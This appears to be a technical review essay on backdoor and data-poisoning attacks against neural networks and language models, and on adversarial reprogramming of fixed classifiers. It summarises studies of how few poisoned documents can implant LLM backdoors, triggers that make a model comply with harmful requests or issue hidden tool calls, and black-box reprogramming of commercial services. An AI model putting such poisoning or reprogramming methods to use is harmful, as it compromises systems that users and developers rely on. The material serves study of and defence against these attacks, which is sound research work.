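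A network that had memorised the exact pixels of a trigger should not respond to an altered one. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the opacity, size or distortion of triggers in seven kinds of attack. Networks trained on a weak trigger generally responded to stronger versions too, often more reliably than to the version from training. Networks trained on a strong trigger responded less well to weaker versions. A ResNet-18 trained on a fully opaque patch gave the attacker's label to 99.65% of test images with the same patch and to 91.62% when the patch was 70% opaque, but very faint versions failed. Lin and colleagues call this overfitting. It looks more like a response that grows with the strength of the trigger, as in a linear classifier, than a lookup of a stored pattern. Training on a mixture of full and 10%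 opacity made the network respond to a much wider range of opacities. Its lowest success rate across the test opacities was 92.77%, compared with 10.61% for the best single training opacity.

Peinemann and colleagues' one-poison attack showed that a model can learn a rule from even a single example. Something similar can happen without an attacker. *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) studied features that appear on only one training image, and found that networks memorise them early in training, despite common measures against overfitting such as dropout and data augmentation. The paper calls backdoor attacks fundamentally different because they use a patch optimised to change the model's outputs. But Gu and colleagues did not optimise their stickers, so this difference does not apply to every backdoor attack. In both cases, the network links its output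 to a property that is irrelevant to the task.

### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is simply another feature in the data. To demonstrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the label "cat". A network trained on these pictures tended to answer "cat" when shown a picture of something else with a hat added. This is a clean-label backdoor attack with a hat as the trigger. But a collection might contain many cats in hats by chance, and a network trained on it would learn the same rule.

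In their other demonstration, adding a small tennis ball to a picture made a network trained on unmodified ImageNet classify the picture as "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that antlers similarly tend to make CIFAR-10 networks classify other animals as deer. Such patterns are natural backdoors, meaning they work as triggers even though no attacker put them in the training set.

The hat is the better example of the two, because a hat is not evidence of whether an animal is a cat. The network learned the connection only because of how the dataset was put together, whether by design or by chance. By contrast, a picture with a tennis ball in it contains a tennis ball, so the network's answer is not plainly wrong, and antlers are good evidence for a deer. It is doubtful that either the tennis ball or the antlers count as a backdoor under Manoj and Blum's condition that a trigger must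 not change the true label.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude from these cases that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. Defences against poisoning often borrow methods from robust statistics, where most of the data come from a known type of distribution and an adversary supplies the rest. If the honest data follow a bell curve, for instance, a cluster of points far outside the curve is suspicious. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. Suppose a defender finds 500 pictures of cats in hats. The pictures are normal if honest photographers often put hats on cats, but otherwise they may be poisoned. The defender cannot tell which is true from the pictures alone.

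Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, stated or not. Common ones are that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal activations, that the trigger is small, and that poisoned examples do not help the network on clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues point to attacks that violate each of these. The hat, for example, is not a small change to the picture.

This argument is convincing, but it rests on examples rather than a formal proof of impossibility, and it applies only to a defender without outside knowledge. Real defenders usually have some. If 500 images from the same unknown contributor have an identical red square in the same corner, a defender has good reason to be suspicious, because cameras don't produce such squares. The argument is strongest for triggers like the hat, which an attacker has chosen to look natural.

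### Measuring a feature's strength

Calling the trigger a feature would mean little if anything could count as one. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature very broadly, as any function $\phi$ that returns 1 if an input has some property and 0 otherwise. Under this definition, "contains cat ears" is a feature, but so is "is exactly photograph number 31,207", which describes a single stored example.

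Their definition of a feature's strength separates the two. Take a training set $S$ and let $\Phi(S)$ be the examples in it that have the feature. Train many models, each on a random subset $S'$ of $S$. Then pick an example $z$ that has the feature and look only at the models that did not train on $z$ but did train on exactly $k$ other examples with the feature. Averaging the models' output on $z$, and then averaging over all such $z$, gives the output function:

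$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\Phi(S)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z;S') \,\big|\, |\Phi(S')| = k,\; z\notin S'\big]\Big]$$

Here $f(z;S')$ measures how strongly a model trained on $S'$ favours the label that $z$ has in the training set. The feature's strength at $k$ is the effect of one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature, since a few more pictures of it quickly improve the model on that breed. Grass is a weak one. The condition $z \notin S'$ matters most for the question of memorisation, because it means a feature can be strong only if what the model learned from some examples carries over to others. The strength of a feature that appears in only one photograph cannot be computed, because that photograph would have to be both in the training set and left out of it.

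Khaddaj and colleagues measured the strength of a trigger on CIFAR-10. They added a small red square to 500 random training images, 1% of the total, and changed their labels to one class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, so the number of poisoned images varied from model to model but was typically about 250. The more poisoned images a model had trained on, the more its output on new triggered images shifted towards the attacker's label. Its output on clean images did not depend on that number. If the model had memorised its poisoned images one by one, there would have been no reason for them to affect its output on other triggered images.

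Any working backdoor must be a strong feature for some $k$. Without poisoned examples, models rarely give the attacker's label to triggered inputs, so $g_\phi(0)$ is low. With all $p$ poisoned examples, they nearly always do, so $g_\phi(p)$ is high. Somewhere in between, adding one more poisoned example must raise the output by at least the average increase per example, $(g_\phi(p)-g_\phi(0))/p$.

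For other values of $k$, even a very effective backdoor can have a strength close to zero. This happened in another experiment, where Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of the images and trained each model on half the dataset. Each half contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and a few more or fewer made no difference because the network had already learned the rule. When they trained on 30% of the data instead, with about 750 poisoned images per model, the trigger's strength was much higher.

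Khaddaj and colleagues then assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, and use this assumption to build a method for finding poisoned examples. They argue that any stronger natural feature would itself make a more effective trigger. In seven of their eight attack settings, adding poisoned images affected other poisoned images far more than clean ones. The exception was the 5% case, which they fixed by using the smaller training sets. These tests support the idea that triggers are strong features, but they do not prove that a trigger is stronger than every natural feature, because they measured how different images respond to the trigger and did not measure all the other features. The experiments also used ResNet-9, an image network much smaller than the largest models of 2023.

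### Feature learning makes triggers cheaper

If a trigger is a feature, networks that are good at learning features should be easier to backdoor. Seddik and Seddik, in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked this out exactly for a very small model. Their inputs come from two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each label, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one cloud, adds the trigger $\alpha v$ to each input and gives it the other label. Here $v$ is a direction, $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength, and $\pi$ stands for the poison fraction within that class, not for 3.14. The classifier is a single quadratic neuron:

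$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second measures how far the input lies along a feature direction $u$, squares the result and multiplies it by $\beta/2$.

Without poison, training sets $\beta$ to zero because the squared term doesn't help with the real task. The two clouds are mirror images, and squaring removes the sign that distinguishes them. Poisoned inputs lie far out in the direction of the trigger, so the squared term can detect them if $u$ points that way. Training on poisoned data thus turns a part of the neuron that clean data leave unused into a trigger detector. In this model, the backdoor is both a learned feature and a use of spare capacity.

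Seddik and Seddik compare two regimes. In the frozen-feature regime, training cannot change $u$. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the trigger, so the squared term has almost no effect and they treat the model as a linear classifier. In the feature-learning regime, $u$ aligns with the trigger as closely as possible.

Let $A$ be the trigger's strength measured in units of the data's spread in that direction. In the frozen-feature regime, training gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to $\pi A$. A triggered input is shifted along that direction by $A$, so its score changes by an amount proportional to $\pi A \times A = \pi A^2$. In the feature-learning regime, $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi A^2$ and the squared feature of a triggered input is about $A^2$, which gives $\pi A^4$. The attacker needs a certain change in the score, so these products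 have to stay constant as the poison fraction shrinks:

$$A \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{ (frozen features)} \qquad\qquad A \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{ (feature learning)}$$

With 100 times less poison, the trigger has to be $100^{1/2} = 10$ times stronger in the frozen-feature regime but only $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times stronger with feature learning. With 10,000 times less, the factors are 100 and 10.

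The theory also gives the attack success rate when the poison fraction is small and the trigger is strong:

$$\Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{G}{G+4}\right), \qquad G = 2\pi A^2 \ \text{ or } \ G = \pi A^4$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, and $S$ is the distance of each cloud's centre from the origin in units of the spread. The clean accuracy is $\Phi(S)$, so $S = 1.5$ corresponds to 93%. For an attack success rate of 90%, $G$ must then be about 12.6. At a poison fraction of 1%, this requires a trigger strength of about 25 with frozen features and 6 with feature learning. At 0.01%, it requires about 251 and 19. Clean accuracy hardly changes in either regime. Attack success has the same upper limit in both, about 98.5% in this example, but feature learning approaches it with a weaker trigger.

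Seddik and Seddik tested the laws on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They did not train on the images themselves. They calculated the mean and spread of each dataset, drew 10,000 artificial points from bell curves with the same values, and searched for the weakest trigger that reached 60% or 90% success. For poison fractions from 1% to 36%, the required strength followed both laws closely. They also report success rates at fixed trigger strengths. At a poison fraction of 1%, these were:

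| Classes | Strength $\alpha$ | Success, frozen features | Success, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 8 | 1 | 15% | 97% |
| MNIST, 3 and 8 | 5 | 59% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover and coat | 1 | 7% | 95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover and coat | 5 | 25% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ship and bird | 1 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, ship and bird | 5 | 42% | 99% |

The gap is large, but feature learning may not account for all of it. On MNIST the feature-learning model had a clean accuracy of 97% and the other only 85%, although the theory predicts that the two should be equal. The models must have differed in some way that the theory leaves out. More reassuring evidence comes from an ordinary neural network trained both ways, which also needed a weaker trigger when its features were free to change than when they were nearly frozen.

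The theory assumes that feature learning turns $u$ towards the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik let training determine the direction, its alignment with the trigger was between 64% and 95% of the maximum in the cases they tried. The attack success rate stayed within 0.03 of the best possible value, so the assumption seems reasonable for this small model.

Their account of which triggers are most effective seems mistaken. They write that a trigger is more effective in directions where the data vary a lot, but their own formula implies the opposite, since it divides the trigger's strength by the spread. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) also find that the most damaging direction is the one where the data vary least, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' earlier result and with the idea of unused directions.

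Flynn and colleagues consider an attacker who can use any trigger strength in training but only a fixed one afterwards, perhaps because a sticker on a sign has to stay small. Increasing the training strength then helps only up to a point. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the classifier has a weight of 1 on the real evidence. If the poisoned example $(1,2)$ has the label −, the second weight must be below −0.5. If the attacker trains with $(1,20)$ instead, any weight below −0.05 is enough, and a trigger of $(0,2)$ may then lower the score by little more than 0.1. Flynn and colleagues proved that the learned response to the trigger rises with training strength, peaks and then declines. They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison. Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as their attacks were usually most successful when the training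 trigger was about as strong as the test trigger.

### The number of poisoned documents in language models

Seddik and Seddik present their work as a possible explanation for a surprising result about language models. Developers train larger models on more text, so researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need more poisoned samples to compromise them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number stays roughly the same.

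The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained versions on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50.

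The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at about the same stage of training, when they had seen the same number of poisoned documents.

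Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where a trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of harmless, clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on success.

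The fine-tuning experiment shows that unrelated data do not dilute a backdoor, but it doesn't show what many more refusals would do. In every run, half of the harmful requests in the training set were poisoned with the trigger, and the other half lacked it and were followed by refusals. The additional clean data were ordinary instructions, which gave the model little reason to unlearn the trigger.

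*SilentCall* (2026), a newer study of fine-tuning, supports the importance of the number of poisoned examples. It installed backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls, using 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, and success became common from about 1,000. There was no steady trend with the fraction of examples that were poisoned. With too few clean examples, the model misbehaved even without the trigger.

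The number needed clearly depends on the behaviour, the model and the kind of training, since 250 documents were enough in one case and 750 examples were too few in another. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the developers of the Apertus language models put 50 conversations with a trigger into the training data, each repeated twice, but in early tests the released models did not respond to the trigger reliably. Souly and colleagues' largest model is also small by 2026 standards, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

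Seddik and Seddik's law does not explain why the number of poisoned examples needed stayed constant in Souly and colleagues' experiments, where the training set grew but the trigger did not change. At a fixed trigger strength, $\pi A^4$ stays constant only if the poison fraction $\pi$ does, so an attacker facing 20 times as much clean data would need 20 times as many poisoned examples. To keep the number constant, the attacker would have to make the trigger $20^{1/4} \approx 2.1$ times stronger. With the same trigger and the same number of poisoned examples, the success rate in the example with $S = 1.5$ would fall from 90% to about 16%. Feature learning doesn't reduce this drop, because $G$ is proportional to $\pi$ in both regimes. It helps only an attacker who can strengthen the trigger. Flynn and colleagues' formula for squared loss leads to a similar conclusion, because even at the best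 training strength, the learned response shrinks with the square root of the poison fraction when that fraction is small.

The mismatch may arise partly because these theories let clean data vary in every direction, including the trigger's, so more clean data require more poison, as in the earlier disc example. But if a language model's trigger is a rare string that appears in no clean document, training on clean text does little to make the model unlearn the string's meaning. In Seddik and Seddik's formula, this corresponds to zero spread in the trigger's direction, where a trigger of any strength works at any poison fraction. Manoj and Blum's bound on the number of poisoned examples, which does not depend on the amount of clean data, applies to the same kind of case.

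Another reason is that Seddik and Seddik calculate the result of perfect training on unlimited data. Their theory includes the fraction of data that is poisoned, but not the number of examples or training steps. Souly and colleagues suspect that steps matter, because the Pythia model needed more poisoned examples in total when many were packed into the same training step. A model might need a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution. None of these explanations has yet led to a formula that predicts the number 250.

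### Lookup memory and language circuits

Some recent language models have a component that is literally a memory. Engram, a design from DeepSeek, uses short sequences of tokens as addresses in a large table of learned numbers. The model fetches the entries for the current text, and a gate controls how much of them it adds to its internal state. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) confines a backdoor to this component. The attacker has white-box access to a finished model, retrains only the memory component and passes the altered model on, without poisoning anyone's training data.

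They first used a small model with 14.2 million parameters that chose one of five tools. After they retrained 72 table rows and the weights that connect the table to the rest of the model, 96.6% of triggered inputs received the attacker's label, compared with 0.1% of the same inputs without the trigger. Clean accuracy was 99.6%. Replacing the fetched entries with the original model's reduced success to 0.15%, and closing the gate reduced it to 0.32%. When they copied the altered memory outputs into the original model, success was again 96.6%. The backdoor therefore works entirely through the memory component.

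The table did not have to store anything new, which weakens this result as evidence that triggers are memorised. With every table entry frozen and only the connecting weights retrained, the attack still succeeded on 90.3% of triggered inputs. Fogel and colleagues also left the table unchanged in their test on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters and a similar component. After they changed 0.019% of its parameters, the trigger produced harmful answers to 47.8% of requests from one standard set and 64.0% from another, compared with 0.9% and 0% without the trigger. A version trained on requests from the second set reached 45.0% on the first, so it had learned a rule that carried over to new requests. BadEngram shows that a backdoor can be placed in a lookup memory, but it provides no evidence that poisoned training data would put one there, because the attackers chose the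 location themselves.

Models that acquired their triggers during normal training are better evidence about ordinary backdoors. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, deliberately put harmless triggers in the training text. Each is a phrase of three Latin words that makes the model continue an English text in French or German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads (units that pass information between positions in a text) involved in this switch. They replaced the output of one head at a time and measured how much the probability of the foreign-language continuation changed. They compared the ten most important heads for the trigger with the ten most important for recognising the language of ordinary text. Three to six of the ten were the same, depending on the language and the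 model, which is far more than chance would produce. The trigger apparently uses parts the model already had for choosing its output language.

But the model still has to recognise the phrase, and clean text would not have taught it to do so. Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger forms within the first quarter of the model's layers. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, single features separated triggered text from ordinary text and translation requests almost perfectly, especially when the autoencoder's training data contained extra triggered examples.

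Recognising the trigger and producing the response were partly separate. Features inside the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer often detected the trigger well, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, had more effect. Switching off a selected group of them in the middle of the model reduced the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points, and activating a single one could produce French without any trigger. For German, the detectors worked just as well but the interventions had almost no effect, perhaps because the models had seen so little German in training. Removing a feature that responds only to the trigger may therefore fail to disable the backdoor.

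## How a fixed network is made to do a new task

An adversarial program can only use responses the network already has. Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that these responses can be enough even for a task unrelated to the original one.

### A learned frame around a small picture

"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" describes attacks on six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. One of them, Inception V3, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour channels, scaled so that every value lies between −1 and 1. The new task was to count the white squares in pictures of 36 × 36 pixels, each with one to ten squares in random positions.

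The attacker puts the small picture $\tilde{x}$ in the centre of a large image whose other values are all zero. Call the result $\tilde{X}$. The program $P$ then fills the area around the picture:

$$P = \tanh(W \odot M), \qquad X_{\text{adv}} = \tilde{X} + P$$

$W$ is a table of trainable numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and is separate from the network's weights $\theta$. $M$ is a mask of the same size, with 0 in the centre and 1 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so the program always consists of valid pixel values. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the program is zero in the centre and leaves the small picture unchanged. Elsayed and colleagues used the mask only to make the images easier to look at, and the attack works without it.

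Let $y$ be the correct count for a picture and $h_g(y)$ the ImageNet label, one of the first ten, that stands for it, so $h_g$ is the output mapping read backwards. The attacker looks for the table that minimises

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \Big( -\log \Pr\big[h_g(y) \,\big|\, X_{\text{adv}}\big] + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2 \Big)$$

Here $\Pr$ is the probability the network gives to that label. Its negative logarithm is about 0.1 when the probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%, so the first term, averaged over the training pictures, is lower when the network is confident and correct. $\lVert W \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of the entries in $W$. It penalises programs with large entries, and the constant $\lambda$ (0.01 for counting) sets the weight of this penalty.

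After training, the attacker only has to add the frame to each new picture and translate the network's answer, so the network does nearly all the computing.

### What the 2018 results rule out

Elsayed and colleagues trained a separate program for each network and each task. Besides counting, the tasks were to classify MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, and MNIST digits with shuffled pixels.

| New task | Accuracy, Inception V3 | Range across all six networks |
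|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | 99.93% | 97.63–99.99% |
| MNIST digits | 97.53% | 94.96–97.53% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 69.11% | 58.58–69.11% |
| MNIST digits, shuffled pixels | 97.09% | 96.78–97.17% |

All six networks are long out of date, but these results still rule out two simple explanations. The accuracies for digits and photographs come from test images not used to train the program. A program that only made the network give the right answers for its training images would have scored about 10% on the test images.

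Reprogramming does not depend on the new images resembling the old ones. Accuracy on shuffled digits was about the same as on normal digits, and slightly higher for some networks, even though a shuffled digit looks like scattered dots and has no strokes or outlines that a network could match to the edges and shapes in photographs.

The original training still matters, since most networks with random weights were much harder to reprogram. Shuffled digits are also easier to classify than they look. If the shuffle is the same for every image, each pixel carries the same information as before, and a classifier can do well by weighing pixels one at a time. CIFAR-10 photographs are harder to classify that way. Elsayed and colleagues compare their accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of fully connected networks, a simple design that doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours.

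A program can be less conspicuous than a large frame. The attack on digits still worked, with lower accuracy, when the program covered few pixels or changed them almost invisibly. Elsayed and colleagues also hid the whole task in an ordinary photograph. They shuffled the digit's pixels, scaled down both digit and program, and added them to the same ImageNet picture each time, so the results looked much like the original photograph.

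### Why a linear model only gets a new threshold

Suppose a linear model receives the new-task input $\tilde{x}$ and the program $p$ together as one long list of numbers. Its score is

$$v_x^\top \tilde{x} + v_p^\top p + b$$

where $v_x$ and $v_p$ are the fixed weights on the two parts and $b$ is a constant, often called the bias. The term $v_p^\top p$ is the same for every input, so the program has the same effect as a change to $b$. It can raise or lower all the scores together and so make the model favour one label, but it can't alter how the model weighs $\tilde{x}$. If one input scores 3 points higher than another, it does so under every program.

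In a deep network, adding a program to the image only has the same effect as shifting the constants in the first layer. The nonlinear functions that follow make the network reprogrammable by letting the program and the image interact. In contrast, an attacker can often find ordinary adversarial examples by treating the network as linear.

Two units are enough to show the interaction. Many networks use a nonlinear function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input $x$, one program value $p$ and fixed weights:

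$$f(x,p) = \text{ReLU}(x-p) + \text{ReLU}(p-x) - 1 = |x-p| - 1$$

The network answers + if the score is positive and − if it is negative. These are the scores for three inputs under three programs:

| Input | $p = 0$ | $p = 2$ | $p = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| $x = 2$ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| $x = 4$ | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The network classifies the inputs 0, 2 and 4 as −, +, + when $p = 0$ and as +, −, + when $p = 2$, with the same weights. A linear model cannot produce the second labeling, because its score either steadily rises or falls with $x$.

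The program determines which unit is active. When $x$ is greater than $p$, only $\text{ReLU}(x-p)$ is above zero, so the score rises as $x$ increases. When $x$ is less than $p$, only $\text{ReLU}(p-x)$ is above zero, so the score falls as $x$ increases. For $x = 2$, changing $p$ from 0 to 4 therefore changes the effective weight on the input from +1 to −1.

If the attacker can also swap + and − in the output mapping, some program can produce each of the eight ways to label these three inputs. But the fixed weights still impose limits. With a fourth input, $x = 6$, no program can separate 0 and 4 from 2 and 6, because at most one of the four inputs can be within a distance of 1 from $p$.

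### Where the learning happens

Reprogramming trains only the program on the new task's examples. Suppose the attacker wants the small network to label its three inputs +, − and +, and starts from $p = 1$. The scores are 0, 0 and 2, so the first two inputs fall on the boundary between the labels. With the loss $\log(1+e^{-y\cdot\text{score}})$ from the earlier backdoor example, the slopes with respect to $p$ are −0.5, −0.5 and about 0.12, which add up to −0.88. One gradient-descent step with step size 1 moves $p$ to 1.88. The scores become 0.88, −0.88 and 1.12, which give all three inputs the labels the attacker wants.

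In Elsayed and colleagues' attack, the gradient passes back through the fixed weights to the pixels and from there to $W$. Leaving out the penalty term, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = M \odot (1 - P \odot P) \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial X_{\text{adv}}}$$

where $1 - P \odot P$ is the slope of tanh. The last factor is the input gradient. Since $\theta$ stays fixed, the network classifies ordinary photographs exactly as it did before.

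Because $W$ is trained on examples, it can overfit. For Inception V3, the CIFAR-10 program reached 73.1% accuracy on training images and 69.1% on test images, while the gap for digits was only 0.3 percentage points. The penalty on $W$ is meant to reduce this overfitting, which affects only the program.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker without the weights can't compute the input gradient, but can estimate it from the network's outputs alone by making small changes to the input. In the small network, the total loss is 1.5132 at $p = 1$ and 1.5044 at $p = 1.01$. Dividing the change in loss by 0.01 gives a slope of about −0.88, as before.

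A program with hundreds of thousands of values is harder to train this way, because testing each value separately would take too many queries. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, instead nudged all the values at once in random directions. Their method, BAR (black-box adversarial reprogramming), averages the results over $q$ directions:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} d \cdot \frac{L(W+\beta U_j) - L(W)}{\beta}\, U_j$$

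$U_j$ is a random direction of length 1, $\beta$ is the size of the nudge and $d$ is the number of values. If a nudge raises the loss, the estimate points in the direction of the nudge, and the next step goes the opposite way. Each training image requires $q+1$ queries per step, so a better estimate takes more queries.

Tsai and colleagues also changed the output mapping so that each new label is represented by several original labels, whose scores the attacker averages, rather than by one. In one illustration, the fish labels "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" together stand for autism. Choosing the labels the network already tended to give images of each new class improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points over choosing them at random.

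They tested the method on medical images, where training data are scarce. With ImageNet's ResNet-50 as the fixed network, the results were:

| New task | Black-box program | White-box program | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, from brain-scan data | 70.3% | 73.0% | 52.9% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 79.3% | 80.5% | 76.6% |
| Skin cancer types | 81.7% | 82.1% | 76.9% |

The black-box programs were surprisingly close in accuracy to the white-box ones. They also beat fine-tuning, but that result is less convincing. The autism task has two almost equally common classes, so guessing would be right about half the time. Fine-tuning did little better than that, while earlier methods designed for the task had reached 65% to 69%. Tsai and colleagues also left out data augmentation, a standard way to improve fine-tuning when there are few images.

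The attack also worked on commercial services. Clarifai sold a content filter that sorted images into "safe" and four kinds of objectionable content. Tsai and colleagues reprogrammed it to recognise autism with 67.3% accuracy, using about 23,800 queries at a cost of $23.04. The test set had only 104 cases, so the true accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower. They also reprogrammed a traffic-sign classifier hosted by Microsoft for the same task. Its accuracy was 48% with one random direction per step, at a cost of $3.72, and 62% with five, at a cost of $11.16.

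### Programs for text and DNA

A pattern of small numbers cannot be meaningfully added to text, because words are discrete. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) therefore used a program that replaces each token of the new task with a token the network knows. The replacement depends on the token and its neighbours, usually five tokens in all. The program is a table of scores for these replacements. To turn surnames into input for a question classifier, the table needs 5 × 66 × 1,205 entries, or about 398,000, to cover five positions, the 66 characters that occur in the names and the 1,205 words in the network's vocabulary.

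With white-box access, they trained the table on blends of words, which do have gradients, and gradually made the blends more like single words. With black-box access, they used reinforcement learning. The program tried word sequences and received a reward of +1 if the predicted label stood for the right answer and −1 otherwise, so this attack doesn't need the probabilities that BAR relies on.

The question classifier sorted questions into six types, such as those about people, places or abbreviations. Five of these types each stood for a different national origin of surnames. "Henriques" became a meaningless string containing "Who" twice, so the network classified it as a question about a person, which stood for Portuguese. One convolutional network classified surnames with 99.2% accuracy when the attacker had white-box access and 88.9% with black-box access.

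The program might have been doing most of the classifying itself. To check this, Neekhara and colleagues trained a one-layer network that, like the program, processed five tokens at a time. It classified surnames with only 71.5% accuracy. Their white-box attacks beat this kind of network on every task, so the large network must have contributed something. Black-box attacks did not always beat it. One classified questions with 68.6% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the one-layer network, so an attacker would have gained nothing from that attack.

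Three years later, the same group turned text into images in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2021). The program is a table with one learned square of coloured pixels for each word, so it determines what the new-task data look like instead of surrounding them. The attacker arranges the squares for a text in a grid and gives the resulting picture to an ImageNet classifier. A 384 × 384-pixel image has room for 576 squares of 16 × 16 pixels.

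Networks reprogrammed this way classified reviews and news articles about as well as some classifiers trained from scratch. But simple word counts also do well on those tasks, so they are a poor test of what the image network adds. A better test is finding splice junctions in DNA, the boundaries between parts of a gene that a cell keeps and parts it cuts out. Classifiers reached 51% on this task by counting single DNA letters and 72% by counting short sequences. A reprogrammed vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, reached 95.3%, slightly better than the 93.3% of the best network trained from scratch. On a second DNA task it scored 82.6%, while a network trained from scratch scored 86.8%.

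Neekhara and colleagues also showed that the new task can have more labels than the attacker can see from the original task. They sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories using only three ImageNet labels. A small linear layer converted the three probabilities into 14 scores, so in this version the attacker trains the output mapping as well as the program. The vision transformer reached 96.3% accuracy.

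### The same method as visual prompting

Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, used reprogramming as an ordinary tool for adapting models and called the program a visual prompt. They enlarged each image to fill the input and added a learned border 30 pixels wide on top of it. For a 224 × 224 image, the border has 69,840 trainable values.

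Adding a border to the image worked best on CLIP, a model that compares images with written descriptions. CLIP needs no arbitrary output mapping, because the user can write the new labels into sentences such as "This is a photo of a dog" and choose the one that best fits the image. Across 12 datasets, average accuracy rose from 54.2% with the sentences alone to 78.2% with the border added. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's internal features reached 83.1%, and fine-tuning the whole model reached 86.9%. The border's benefit varied greatly between datasets, with accuracy rising from 5.1% to 88.4% on photographs of house numbers but falling slightly on food.

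An ImageNet network, ResNet-50, did much worse, averaging 25.7% with a visual prompt, compared with 72.5% with a linear classifier on its features. Bahng and colleagues suspected that the arbitrary labels were the cause and tested this on pictures of cats and dogs. Accuracy was 100% when a dog label stood for dogs and a cat label for cats, but 62.5% when the labels were swapped. A learned border around a photograph evidently could not overcome a bad output mapping, although the program alone could reverse the small two-unit network's answers.

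"Visual prompt" now has several meanings. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes prompts made of pixels from learned tokens inserted into a transformer's layers. Only pixel prompts work without access to the model's internals. *Whispering to a Blackbox* (2026) uses the term for a learned change to an image's pixels that helps a fixed text-recognition model. This uses the method of reprogramming, but the model still does its original task of reading text.

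Some recent methods put much more of the learning into the output mapping. In *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) give CLIP several descriptions of each class and learn how much weight to give each one. They also learn a table of corrections between classes, so that, for example, evidence for one aircraft model can count against a similar one. With 16 training images per class, the method averaged 82.7% accuracy on 11 datasets, three percentage points more than the best earlier reprogramming method in their comparison.

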